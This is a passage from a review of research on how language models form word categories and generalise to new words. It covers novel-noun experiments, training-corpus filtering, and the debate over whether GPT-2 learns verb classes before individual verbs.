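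A better test compares repeating the shape with repeating the colour. Suppose the model has read "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", where "sallo" is the shape, "lavo" the colour and "glaven" the texture. The researcher then compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, one about a "sallo" zull of another colour and one about a "lavo" zull of another shape, with the same texture word in both. Each sentence repeats one word of the description, so simple copying should not favour either. If shape was the stable feature in training, with α = 0.005, and colours varied freely, the ideal learner favours the first sentence by about 2,000 to 1. The odds are reversed if colour was the stable feature, and even if shape and colour were stable equally often.

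The researcher would therefore train models on all three kinds of text, using the same sentence patterns and word frequencies. A model with an overhypothesis should make opposite choices after training on the first two kinds and have no preference after training on the third. A fixed preference for the first descriptive word would appear after all three, so the researcher could distinguish it from an overhypothesis.

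The model also has to be able to use the new nouns. The researcher could include them in training sentences that reveal no features, such as "I saw a zull", or build them from syllables that occur in other nouns. Before scoring the test, the researcher should check that the model represents different new nouns differently. The control in which the example and the question concern different nouns would then be informative, because an ideal learner should no longer prefer the repeated shape.

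A researcher could test whether a model has learned how uniform categories are by varying α between training texts and comparing the model's probabilities with the formula. A model that had only learned to repeat the previous shape would give similar probabilities in each case, whereas a model that had learned α would give 99.6 per cent after one text and 61 per cent after another. The equivalent of the green marble would be a shape word that had never described a noun in training. Testing the model with this word would show whether it had learned that each kind has one shape or that each kind has one of ten particular shapes.

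The training text should also reward the overhypothesis. Suppose that one learner knows that α is 0.005 and another assumes that it is 1. At the second example of a new noun, the first learner saves about 0.86 bits on the shape word. By the 13th example the saving is only about 0.1 bits, because the second learner has seen the noun's shape so often. If the same text comes round again, a model can simply store the shape of each noun. Many nouns with a few examples each would therefore be better than 32 nouns with 12 to 16 examples. (More varied training data is also one of the proposed remedies for a failure to generalise.)

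Finally, the researcher should run Kemp's model on the same test items before training any transformers. On Cacioli's second-order items, it would have scored about 50 per cent, which would have revealed the problem.

### Urns, Markov chains and pictures

Some recent experiments use much of this design. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict balls drawn from urns. Each sequence came from one urn, and each urn had its own proportions of different kinds of ball. The researchers compared the models' predictions with those of two ideal learners. One knew only the urns from training and tried to work out which of them a sequence came from. The other assumed that an urn could contain any mixture and estimated the mixture from the balls seen so far.

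Transformers trained on a few urns behaved like the first learner, and those trained on many behaved like the second. Those trained on an intermediate number started out behaving like the second learner and later behaved like the first, much as Wang and colleagues' larger models generalised before they memorised. A transformer that behaves like the second learner applies what it has learned about urns in general to a new urn, so next-token prediction can produce a kind of second-order generalisation.

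Unlike in Goodman's bags, Wurgaft and colleagues made every mixture of balls equally likely in their urns. One set of experiments used eight kinds of ball, which in Kemp's terms means α = 8 and β = 1/8. Drawing one ball then raises the probability that the next is of the same kind only from 12.5 to 22 per cent. The transformers had learned that a single ball is weak evidence about the rest of its urn, so the experiment does not show whether they could learn that each urn holds only one kind of ball when that is the case. Each sequence also contained balls from only one urn, whereas a reader of ordinary text has to use names to work out which sentences concern the same category.

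Tasks based on Markov chains, in which each token depends on the ones just before it, could be adapted to test this. In the version in *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), the best predictor counts how often each token has followed each context and adds a constant to every count, which is Kemp's formula in another notation. If the constant is close to zero, each context nearly always has the same successor, so one observation is enough to predict the next. The token before the gap would then correspond to a noun, and its successor to a shape. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) uses a related hierarchical design, in which what follows a longer context tends to resemble what follows its shorter ending.

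*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) offers a way to measure what a model expects. They let a trained transformer generate many long sequences and calculate the proportion of each token in every sequence. The spread of these proportions across sequences shows which mixtures the model expects. In one demonstration, they trained a transformer on strings of zeros and ones in which every proportion of ones was equally likely. When it generated sequences from an empty prompt, the proportions of ones were spread roughly evenly. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the spread closely matched the exact Bayesian answer.

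This method could detect an overhypothesis without giving the model an example. A researcher would have a model generate a long run of sentences about one new noun, and repeat this many times. A model that has learned that each noun goes with a stable shape would keep to one shape within a run but use different shapes across runs, while a model that has not would mix shapes within a run. The first shape word would have the same probabilities for both models, which is why Cacioli's items could not reveal the difference.

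Studies of large vision-language models, which accept both images and text, use ambiguous examples much like those in the toddlers' test. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) told three such models that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. On average, the models generalised by shape somewhat more than by colour. In this task, the preference for shape was stronger with images than with text, and in text it depended on which feature the description mentioned first.

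Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models an object with an invented name and asked whether the name still fitted after the picture was altered. Changes in shape affected the answers of both models and people more than changes in texture, but the models kept the name for altered objects that people rejected. This is the right kind of question, but the experiments cannot show where the shape bias came from, because the models had trained on images as well as text and nobody controlled which categories were in their training data. Their training text probably also included papers about the shape bias, in which "dax" is a common invented noun.

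## New words given to models trained on real text

Cacioli's models could do little with a new noun because training had given its embedding no information. Other experiments start with a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers add a token with a fresh embedding, train only that embedding on one or a few sentences, and then test the new word in different sentences, where only its category can help the model.

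### One sentence for each new word

Kim and Smolensky (2021), in *Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models*, adapted this method from an experiment with infants. They trained BERT on one sentence for each of two invented words, such as "A ___ needs two people" for a noun and "She ___ at the group" for a verb. Both sentences were the same length and had the new word in the same place, so its position did not reveal its category. BERT then had to choose between the two words to fill gaps such as "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___" and "The colonel ___ us to a hotel".

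BERT scores a word for a gap by taking the dot product of the word's embedding and a vector, h, that it computes from the rest of the sentence. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, a training step on the new word's own sentence makes the change

change in the new word's embedding ∝ (1 − p) × h

where p is the probability that BERT currently gives the word in that gap. The embedding moves towards h, which already has high dot products with the embeddings of familiar nouns. If BERT computes a similar vector for the gap in the test sentence, the new word will score highly there too. The test therefore depends on whether BERT computes similar vectors for gaps that call for the same kind of word.

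The table compares the results with those of Misra and Kim, who used random points from the regions of familiar words in place of trained embeddings. Chance is 50 per cent in both cases.

| Pair of categories | New word trained on one sentence | Random point among familiar words |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88% | 81% |
| Verb and adjective | 87% | 70% |
| Noun and adjective | 83% | 80% |
| Verb and adverb | 79% | 87% |
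| Adjective and adverb | 71% | 93% |
| Noun and adverb | 67% | 89% |

The trained words did worst on the pairs with adverbs, but the random points did well on those pairs. BERT's embeddings therefore have a usable region for adverbs, and the difficulty was probably in getting a new word into that region from a single sentence.

Misra and Kim also tracked the new words' embeddings during training. Wherever it started, each embedding moved closer to those of familiar words in the right category, with new nouns moving towards known nouns and new adjectives towards known adjectives.

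Kim and Smolensky point out that BERT needed an average of 51 passes over its two sentences, even with a very high learning rate, whereas an English speaker can often place a word after hearing it once. But the number of passes depends partly on the step size and the embedding's starting point, and repeating a sentence adds no new evidence about the word. A more serious limitation is that they chose when to stop training by checking BERT's accuracy on other sentences of the same kind as the test. The percentages therefore measure BERT's accuracy at a favourable stopping point, chosen using information from outside the two training sentences.

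### French gender in next-word models

In "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", much of the evidence that the missing word is a verb comes after the gap. BERT can use that evidence to predict the word, whereas a next-token model cannot. A next-token model can still learn from what follows a word, because it uses the word's embedding to predict later tokens. But BERT's success does not show that training in one direction produces categories as useful as BERT's.

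In *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024) trained a recurrent network and a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind GPT, on next-word prediction using 80 million words of French Wikipedia. French nouns are masculine or feminine, and articles, adjectives, participles and some pronouns have to agree with them. A noun's meaning usually doesn't determine its gender, so a learner has to work out the gender from the words that agree with the noun.

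The researchers made each new noun by averaging the embeddings of two nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as "bague" (ring, feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine). They taught the model the noun's gender through one kind of agreement and tested it on another. For example, they might train the model on "j'ai vu la" ("I saw the", with the feminine article) followed by the new noun. They would then check whether, after "je ne vois pas de" ("I don't see a") and the noun, the model gave the feminine "verte" ("green") a higher probability than the masculine "vert".

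Training consisted of a single update to the embeddings. After one example with an article, the recurrent network chose the right adjective for 96.5 per cent of masculine nouns and 82.4 per cent of feminine ones. The transformer reached 98.0 and 88.6 per cent after five examples. The models could also use an adjective's gender to choose between the relative pronouns "lequel" and "laquelle" ("which"). In these sentences the researchers used the article "l'", which hides a noun's gender, so only the adjective revealed it. The recurrent network scored about 94 per cent for both genders after one example, and the transformer averaged about the same after five.

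The new noun had never occurred with either form of the word the models had to choose, so they could not have succeeded by remembering which words had occurred with it. However, their task was easier than BERT's because the new noun started with the average meaning and grammar of two real nouns. The models already had a noun and only needed to move it towards one of two genders.

The noun's embedding may not have held all the information either, because the update could change every embedding in the model. In the transformer, the update substantially changed the embedding of the masculine article "le", even when "le" was not in the training sentences. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer may group nouns, articles and adjectives that occur together, without treating gender as a property of the noun that the other words agree with. They conclude that their results do not establish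 whether the models have an abstract category of gender.

People did no better on a similar task. Twenty-five French speakers saw an invented noun in one sentence and then completed another. They averaged above 75 per cent when an article had shown them the noun's gender, but were almost at chance in choosing the feminine relative pronoun when an adjective or participle had shown it. The example stayed on the screen, so forgetting it cannot explain the errors, but people may have used the invented noun's ending to guess its gender. The models had no endings to use, because each word was a single token.

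### New nouns and a new verb

Languages have regularities that connect one kind of sentence with another. English speakers who learn that they can say "she sprayed paint onto the door" also know that they can say "she sprayed the door with paint" and "paint was what the door was sprayed with". Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, tested whether BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, could apply such regularities to new words.

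In the first experiment, the invented noun "thax" named something that people spray or load, and "gorx" named the thing they spray it on or load it into. The models trained on just 12 short sentences, such as "I sprayed the thax onto the door", and this training changed only the embeddings of the new nouns. In a test with 78 sentence types, including questions such as "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?", the three models put the right noun in the right place 81 to 89 per cent of the time.

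The embeddings suggest that the models succeeded by treating each new noun like nouns they already knew. "Thax" became similar to nouns for substances, and "gorx" to nouns for countable objects. In a further set of sentences, the probabilities of the two new nouns closely followed those that the original models had given to the familiar nouns (correlations of 0.77 to 0.79). The models therefore did not need a general rule connecting one sentence type with another, as long as they had learned separately which nouns suit each type.

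The second experiment tried to remove this option with an invented verb, "blork". Six nouns were its subjects and six others were its objects, chosen so that the models did not clearly predict which noun went where. The models trained on active sentences of the form "The [subject] has always blorked the [object]". A model that connects active and passive sentences for verbs in general should predict that the objects of the active verb will become the subjects of the passive one.

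| Sentences with "blork" | Accuracy across eight models |
|---|---|
| Active, subject noun first | 64–80% |
| Active, object noun first (as in some questions) | 49–65% |
| Passive, object noun first | 21–56% |

Most of the models scored below chance, again 50 per cent, on passive sentences, so they tended to put the nouns in each other's places. Wilson and colleagues infer that the models had learned a linear pattern, in which one set of nouns comes before the verb and the other after it. This happened even though the sentences used to choose which stage of training to test included passives, which should have favoured models that got the passive right.

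A few English verbs, such as "cost", have no passive, though (nobody says "Five dollars are cost by five tickets"). When Wilson and colleagues tested "cost" in the original models, they found the same reversed pattern as with "blork", so a model might have treated "blork" as a verb of this kind. They acknowledge that this makes the passive results inconclusive. The active sentences with the object first are better evidence, because even "cost" allows them ("It was five dollars that the tickets cost"). Most of the models were close to chance on these sentences.

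The comparison with the nouns is not quite fair. Training only the embedding of "blork" did not work even for the training sentences, so the researchers adjusted all the weights, with a penalty for changing the models' other predictions. Real verbs also rarely go with arbitrary sets of nouns. Wilson and colleagues did not test any people, but they think people would pass the test. They imagine video game players who learn that they can "blork" only mushrooms, clocks and starfish.

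Spanish verbs show why a human comparison matters. In verbs such as "poner" ("to put"), the "I" form, "pongo", shares its stem with all the subjunctive forms ("ponga", "pongas") but not with the other present-tense forms ("pones", "pone"). Neither the meaning nor the sound of these forms explains the grouping. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of transformer to produce verb forms letter by letter. The models learned from tables of forms rather than text, so they were not language models.

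Three of the five kinds of model recovered the grouping for real verbs that were not in their training data. Given invented verbs, they extended the irregular stem from one subjunctive form to another but not to the "I" form. Spanish speakers used it more readily in the "I" form. However, only 33 per cent of the speakers' responses used the irregular stem, according to *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), so they are not a standard of perfect generalisation for judging the models.

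### Removing a construction from the training text

Researchers can also make a construction new to a model by removing it from ordinary text and training the model from scratch on what remains. The words are still familiar, but the model has never seen them in that arrangement. Linguists distinguish direct evidence for a construction, meaning examples of it, from indirect evidence, from which a learner has to infer that the construction is possible. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) uses this distinction to test language models.

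Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" comes before a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in 100 million words of text, about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained next-token transformers on the text with and without these phrases. To get a test item right, a model had to score the phrase higher than four altered versions, including "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

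Models trained on text containing the construction got about 70 per cent of the items right, and models trained without it got 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25 per cent, which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. But all four use the score of the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the right one first 20 per cent of the time. Even against this higher baseline, the models trained without the construction did well. A model based on counts of sequences of up to four words got every item wrong.

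Misra and Mahowald might have missed some examples in their search, so they put 300 of the phrases into an ungrammatical word order to measure the effect of a few stray examples. The effect was very small. They also trained models on text in which all the phrases had the order "five beautiful a days". These models got only 37 per cent of the items right for the order they had seen, but about 43 per cent for the real English order, which they had not. The rest of the text must have supported the real construction.

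The researchers also removed other constructions to find out which parts of the text made the missing phrases more probable. The missing phrases became less probable when the training text also lacked phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", in which a plural amount is treated as singular. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look the most similar to the missing ones. Adjectives were about 15 times as likely as numerals to follow "a" or "an" in the original text, and evening this out had one of the largest effects. Some of the models' preference for "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" may therefore come from which words usually follow "a".

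Models trained on about half the examples of the construction generalised better when those examples contained many different adjectives and nouns than when the same ones kept recurring. Reeder and colleagues' participants likewise needed a variety of contexts before they would extend a word freely.

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 15 kinds of evidence, removing each from a separate copy of English Wikipedia. One copy had no sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the subject contains a prepositional phrase. A model trained on that copy could still learn that verbs agree with their subjects, and its training text could still include phrases such as "a sketch of lights" as objects.

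Transformers lost an average of 4.6 percentage points, and recurrent networks 5.4, on the grammar tests that each removal targeted. Patil and colleagues conclude that models can do without direct evidence in most cases. But the losses varied widely. Transformers lost 7.9 points on subjects with prepositional phrases, while recurrent networks lost 23.2. Transformers lost 29.3 points on sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain", in which "only" makes "ever" acceptable.

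Accuracy can also stay the same while a preference weakens. With or without direct evidence, the models always preferred sentences like "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" to versions with "herself", but the average difference in log probability fell from about 8.3 to less than 5 when the direct evidence was removed. A small loss of accuracy also means little if the model did badly to begin with. In one of the 15 cases, even transformers trained on the full text chose correctly only about a third of the time.

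### What the indirect evidence consists of

These experiments did not show which sentences had taught the models about the missing constructions. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for those sentences without deciding in advance what they should look like. They trained transformers almost identical to those of Patil and colleagues on the same text, then used influence functions to rank every training sentence. An influence function estimates how much a model's preference for grammatical sentences would change if one training sentence counted slightly more. Roughly, a sentence ranks highly if changing the weights to predict it better would also strengthen that preference.

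For each of the 15 phenomena, the researchers set aside the direct evidence, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences from the remaining text (about 2.5 per cent of it), and trained the models again. Removing these sentences lowered scores by a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences of the same length with similarly common words. The drop was larger than with random removal for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models. The sentences were fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing them lowered scores by a median of 11.4 points on the phenomenon they supported, but only 0.3 points on the others.

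The influential sentences had only slightly more vocabulary in common with the test sentences than random ones did, but they shared part of the structure at a median of 4.7 times the rate for random sentences. For instance, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" helped the models prefer "this sketch" to "this sketches". The nouns are different, but both sentences have a demonstrative that must agree with its noun.

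If the models generalised by overall similarity between strings of words, removing sentences with similar vocabulary should have reduced their accuracy the most. Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences with the most similar vocabulary, and the models lost less accuracy. This result fits the view that the models have learned a rule, but it fits equally well with Ambridge's later view that a learner compares exemplars it has re-represented in a more abstract form.

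The largest losses were mostly where the models had already been least accurate. Dai and colleagues suggest that in these cases the models depended on a few sentences or on fragile surface patterns. The test sentences came from the same templates as the sentences used for the ranking, so some of the removed sentences may have helped the models with the templates more than with the grammar. The models had only 67 million parameters, and earlier work found that in larger models, influential sentences share fewer words with the test sentences.

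Indirect evidence is not always enough. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which it led to weak generalisation or none, including *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*.

### Placing a word and forming a category

The main objection to the new-word experiments is that the categories existed before the experiments began. BERT had trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books, so the embeddings of familiar nouns were already close together. Placing another word among them shows that the model can use the category, but not how the category formed. The model might have learned early on what nouns have in common and then fitted individual nouns into that pattern. Or it might have learned thousands of nouns separately, each from its own contexts, and ended up with similar embeddings because the contexts were similar. A new noun would behave the same way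 in either case.

Kim and Smolensky raised a narrower form of this objection. They noted that success on their test is necessary but not sufficient for abstraction, since a model could treat the new word like one particular noun it knew. They proposed checking whether a whole region of embeddings worked equally well, which Misra and Kim later did with their random points. But those points came from a region that training had already formed.

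Removing a construction from the training text only partly answers the main objection. Misra and Mahowald controlled all the text their models were trained on, so the models must have learned the missing construction from other sentences. But that text still contained millions of articles, adjectives, numerals and nouns in their usual places, so the models had to combine familiar categories in a new way but did not have to form a new one.

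To study how a category forms, researchers have to follow a model from the start of training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, using an artificial language and small models that fill in masked words, as BERT does. Words of classes A and B formed two patterns, BAA and ABA. M words could accompany only BAA, and N words only ABA. Both patterns contain two A words and one B word, so counting which single words occur together could not separate M from N.

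In the main model, A and B words had formed separate groups by step 4,000, but M and N words did not separate until later, by step 39,200. A model trained on a second language, in which both M and N words accompanied ABA, never separated them, even with 15 times as much training. The researchers conclude that a model first learns a pattern of words, then treats the whole pattern as a unit and can learn its contexts. But the models may not have needed the whole pattern, because two A words are adjacent in BAA and never in ABA.

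## The order in which models learn classes and single words

Wang and colleagues could watch categories form because they trained small models on languages they had invented. Researchers can do the same with real English if a model's developers saved copies of it throughout training. They have used such copies to find out whether a model learns about whole classes of words or single words first. Two accounts of how children learn language imply opposite orders, so finding the order in models seemed to be a way to choose between them.

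### Two accounts of child language

According to the exemplar-first account of Michael Tomasello and others, children first remember particular things they have heard, and general patterns emerge gradually as these memories accumulate. According to the abstraction-first account of Steven Pinker, Lila Gleitman and others, children look for general patterns from the start, such as the link between a noun's position in a sentence and its role in the event. They then use these patterns to learn individual verbs.

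*Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) summarises the evidence for each. Young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard with it, and they learn even basic word order slowly. But they can also use sentence structure to understand sentences with invented verbs, and they make errors such as "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have copied from anyone.

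The exemplar-first account predicts that a learner will treat "give" and "sell" differently before it treats them as a group that contrasts with "go" and "walk". The abstraction-first account predicts the opposite order.

### Four classes of verbs in GPT-2

Jian and Manning tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, using 450 copies saved over 400,000 training steps. They chose four classes of verbs and collected 4,652 sentences from Wikipedia, each cut off just before the noun that the preposition introduces.

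| Class | Verbs | Example | Typical next noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-dative | 35, including "give" and "sell" | "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" | A recipient |
| Motion | 36, including "go" and "walk" | "Toby accordingly goes to the" | A place |
| Reciprocal | 16, including "speak" and "meet" | "Cherry recalled Orr had refused to speak with the" | Another participant |
| Spray-load | 16, including "spray" and "load" | "Ray and Devon then sprayed the table with the" | A substance |

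For each verb, they averaged GPT-2's probabilities for the next token over all the verb's sentences. They then compared every pair of verbs within the first two classes, which share the preposition "to", and within the last two, which share "with". Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

H is the entropy, which measures unpredictability. The divergence is the entropy of the average of the two sets minus the average of their entropies. It is zero if the sets are identical and 0.693 (using natural logarithms) if they have no possible next word in common.

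Suppose that only "family" and "airport" can come next, and that a model gives "family" a probability of 0.8 after "give", 0.6 after "sell" and 0.2 after "walk". The divergence is then 0.193 between "give" and "walk" but only 0.024 between "give" and "sell".

Jian and Manning measured knowledge of classes by counting the verbs whose divergences from verbs in the other class ranked reliably above their divergences from verbs in their own class. They measured knowledge of single verbs by tracking the average divergence between verbs of the same class.

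For the to-dative and motion verbs, differences between the classes appeared 50 steps before differences within them. For the reciprocal and spray-load verbs, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences between classes peaked at step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, while verbs of the same class kept diverging until the end of training. Three runs with different starting weights gave the same results.

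For comparison, Jian and Manning built an exemplar-first learner that counted which words occurred near each verb in the training text and added 0.5 to every count. In this learner, the to-dative verbs first diverged from one another. They became similar, and the two classes became distinct, only as the learner processed more text. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2's order was not simply a property of the text, and that language models have a bias towards forming abstractions. They added that GPT-2 had to learn its categories from the text, whereas in influential abstraction-first accounts of how children learn language, some categories are innate.

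A second experiment extended the comparison to other constructions. Within the first 100 steps, GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't, before it distinguished the four classes. It took longer to separate relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to" from ordinary clauses with the same verb, doing so at a median of step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for to-dative verbs. Single items never began to diverge before the classes did. Jian and Manning see these distinct starting points as further evidence against gradual memorisation, though they acknowledge that the order might only reflect how common each construction is.

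### How firm the 50-step lead is

The lead of 50 steps is the smallest detectable from the saved copies. *Mistral*, the Stanford project that trained these models, saved a copy every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, according to its documentation. The true lead could therefore have been anything from almost nothing to almost 100 steps, and a shorter lead could have gone unnoticed in the other pair of classes.

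Jian and Manning compared classes with the same preposition so that any difference would come from the verb, but their sentences also differ in what comes just before the preposition. In their examples, a to-dative verb has an object there ("burritos to the"), while a motion verb is itself next to the preposition ("goes to the"). The other two classes differ in the same way. GPT-2 might therefore have separated the classes early on based on whether a noun or a verb came before the preposition. Jones and McClelland's small transformer likewise learned to use the adjacent word before it learned to use earlier ones.

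### The same order in learners without classes

Five months later, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner can produce the class-first order without having any classes. They simulated two learners that store each verb separately, so learning about "give" does not affect their predictions for "sell". The simulations had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two verb classes, one with 35 verbs and the other with 36. Each verb had 50 preferred next words, some shared by all the verbs, some shared by its class and some largely its own.

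The first learner starts by giving every word the same probability after every verb. It then moves smoothly towards the correct probabilities, without any of the noise that comes from seeing particular examples:

estimate = (1 − t) × equal probabilities + t × correct probabilities

Here t rises from 0 to 1 as the model learns. If the probabilities in the "family" and "airport" example are the correct ones, the divergences change as follows.

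| Progress (t) | "Give" and "walk" | "Give" and "sell" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.024 | 8 |

This learner acquires both kinds of difference together, and whether one seems to come first depends on how a researcher defines onset. Houghton and Kapatsinski dated the onset of class knowledge to the moment when at least 10 per cent of verbs passed the ranking test. This criterion is relative, because it requires only that divergences between classes be larger than divergences within them, however small both are. In the example, they are larger from the beginning. The criterion for knowledge of single verbs was absolute, because it required the average divergence within classes to exceed 0.01 at three consecutive measurements. "Give" and "sell" do not reach 0.01 until t is about 0.68.

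Houghton and Kapatsinski ran this learner 5,400 times with 108 combinations of settings. The difference between classes appeared first in 85 per cent of runs, and differences between single verbs appeared first in 12 per cent. In the remaining 3 per cent, at least one of the two kinds of difference never appeared. Most exceptions occurred when little distinguished the classes and each verb appeared much more often with a few of its words than with the rest.

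The second learner sees actual examples, one word at a time, and estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(count + k) / (n + kV)

where n is the number of examples of that verb so far, V is the size of the vocabulary and k is a constant. Jian and Manning's comparison learner also added a constant to its counts, with k at 0.5. The formula is a version of the one that Kemp and colleagues used for new categories, except that this learner never adjusts the constant in the light of other verbs. The larger k is, the less a single example changes the prediction.

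| k | Class difference first | Single-verb differences first | Same time | No order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

The order reverses because k determines how much the first few examples change the learner's predictions. Suppose that two verbs of the same class have each occurred once, followed by different words. If k is 0.01, each verb's observed word already has a probability of about 9 per cent, and the divergence between the verbs is 0.059, well above the threshold. The learner appears to have learned to distinguish the verbs, although the difference reflects only which word happened to follow each verb first. If k is 1, each observed word has a probability of only 0.2 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.0002. The difference between classes then has time to build up before the divergence between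 verbs of the same class crosses the threshold.

When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more common than others, the order still reversed, but at a k of about 3 to 5. Varying the divergence threshold between 0.001 and 0.05 made no difference in two representative cases, one for each order. They conclude that the order of the two onsets depends on how strongly a learner reacts to single examples, and that this order cannot establish that the learner learns by abstraction.

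### What survives of each result

Jian and Manning's description of GPT-2 still stands. They found no early stage at which the model had learned the peculiarities of single verbs but did not yet distinguish the classes. This is evidence against GPT-2 being a learner that reacts strongly to its first few examples, and perhaps against using it as a model of children who use each verb only in the patterns they have heard. But it does not show that GPT-2 learned about "give" from sentences with "sell", as an abstraction-first learner should be able to. The comparison with the counting learner no longer supports that conclusion either, because a similar learner with a larger k can produce GPT-2's order.

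Houghton and Kapatsinski have not shown that GPT-2 stores verbs separately, and they leave open the possibility that transformers learn by abstraction. Their simulations used invented word distributions, and they did not rerun the counting learner on real text with larger constants. The values of k are also hard to compare between the two studies, because the total weight of the added constants is k times the vocabulary size. When k = 0.5, the constants add 500 imaginary examples per verb with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but about 25,000 with GPT-2's full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

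Houghton and Kapatsinski also had to choose their own thresholds, because Jian and Manning had identified the onsets of the verb classes by eye from graphs. They write that they could not check the thresholds against GPT-2 because the saved copies are not public, but Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the models, offers the copies for download on its *Download Models* page.

With those copies, a researcher could avoid thresholds by tracking the ratio of the average divergence between classes to the average divergence within them. In the noiseless learner, this ratio hardly changes. In a learner that counts examples, it starts near 1, because chance differences affect all pairs of verbs alike, and then rises. If GPT-2 learns what a class has in common before it learns what distinguishes its members, the ratio should start high and fall. Saxe and colleagues' network with embeddings learned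 in this order, while their network without embeddings behaved much like the noiseless learner. The researcher would have to use the same sentence frame for every verb, as Houghton and Kapatsinski did with "They ___ to the" in a check on another small transformer. In that transformer's first saved copy, the average divergence was 0.0074 both within and between classes, so the model did not yet distinguish the classes.

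Houghton and Kapatsinski also suggest why GPT-2 might behave like a learner with a large k. They cite Kapatsinski's finding that GPT-2 combines what it has learned about a context with the average for similar contexts, which would dampen the effect of single examples. However, a large k pulls each verb's predictions towards equal probabilities for all words, while GPT-2 pulled them towards the average of a group. Using a group average carries information from one context to another, which their own learners cannot do. The finding therefore makes it less likely that GPT-2 stores each verb separately, even if, as they argue, the pooling need not involve any explicit category.

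Jian and Manning do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026.

### Verbs never seen in a construction

A held-out combination can distinguish the two kinds of learner even though the order of learning cannot. If a verb has never occurred in a construction, both the count and n are zero, and the formula gives every word a probability of k/(kV), or 1/V. A learner that stores each verb separately therefore gives "family" and "airport" the same probability after "bequeathed it to the". It also does this if the verb has occurred there, but with neither noun. A learner that shares information between verbs can give "family" a higher probability because of what it has learned from "give" and "sell".

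The experiments with children who understood invented verbs have the same advantage, because the children could not have remembered anything about those verbs. The tests of held-out combinations in small artificial languages have it too. In those tests, models generalised early and memorised later.

*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (Misra and Kim, 2024) describes a comparable test with real verbs. Verbs such as "give" occur in two patterns ("give a book to the library" and "give the library a book"), but some verbs allow only one. Misra and Kim trained small next-token transformers on about 4 million words of speech to American children. They found 26 verbs that occurred in only one of the two patterns in this text. In English generally, 12 of these verbs allow both patterns and 14 do not.

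The models treated the missing pattern as more acceptable for the 12 verbs than for the 14. A learner that stored each verb's patterns separately would have had no basis for distinguishing the two groups, since it had never seen any of these verbs in the missing pattern. The models must have used something else about the verbs, such as their resemblance to verbs that occur in both patterns. The difference was modest, about 0.29 standard deviations for one pattern and 0.08 for the other. Misra and Kim had used this test to help choose the size and settings of their models, so the result is probably somewhat inflated.

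They also adapted Kim and Smolensky's method to teach their models an invented verb, "pilked", from a single sentence that used it in one pattern, then measured the probability of sentences that used it in the other pattern. A researcher could repeat the procedure on copies of a model saved at different points in training. If a model could already extend "pilked" to the other pattern before it had learned much about individual verbs, this would be evidence of early abstraction, because a learner without classes could not do the same.

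Such a test would not rule out every exemplar theory, though. Houghton and Kapatsinski call their learners exemplar models, but these learners cannot draw analogies between verbs. Ambridge and many other exemplar theorists regard such analogies as the source of new sentences. A learner that remembered only sentences could also pass the test by comparing "pilked" with similar verbs. Testing on held-out combinations shows whether a learner applies what it learned about one verb to another, but not whether it does so through a stored category or through similarity.

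### Whether class and item knowledge can be separated

Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether it makes sense to ask which kind of knowledge comes first. Learning how "give" behaves includes learning what it shares with "sell" but not with "go". They therefore argue that class knowledge is part of what a model knows about each verb rather than a separate layer above it, and that the distinction between class knowledge and verb knowledge may be ill-defined for distributed representations. They trace the idea to Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, and it resembles Ambridge's later position.

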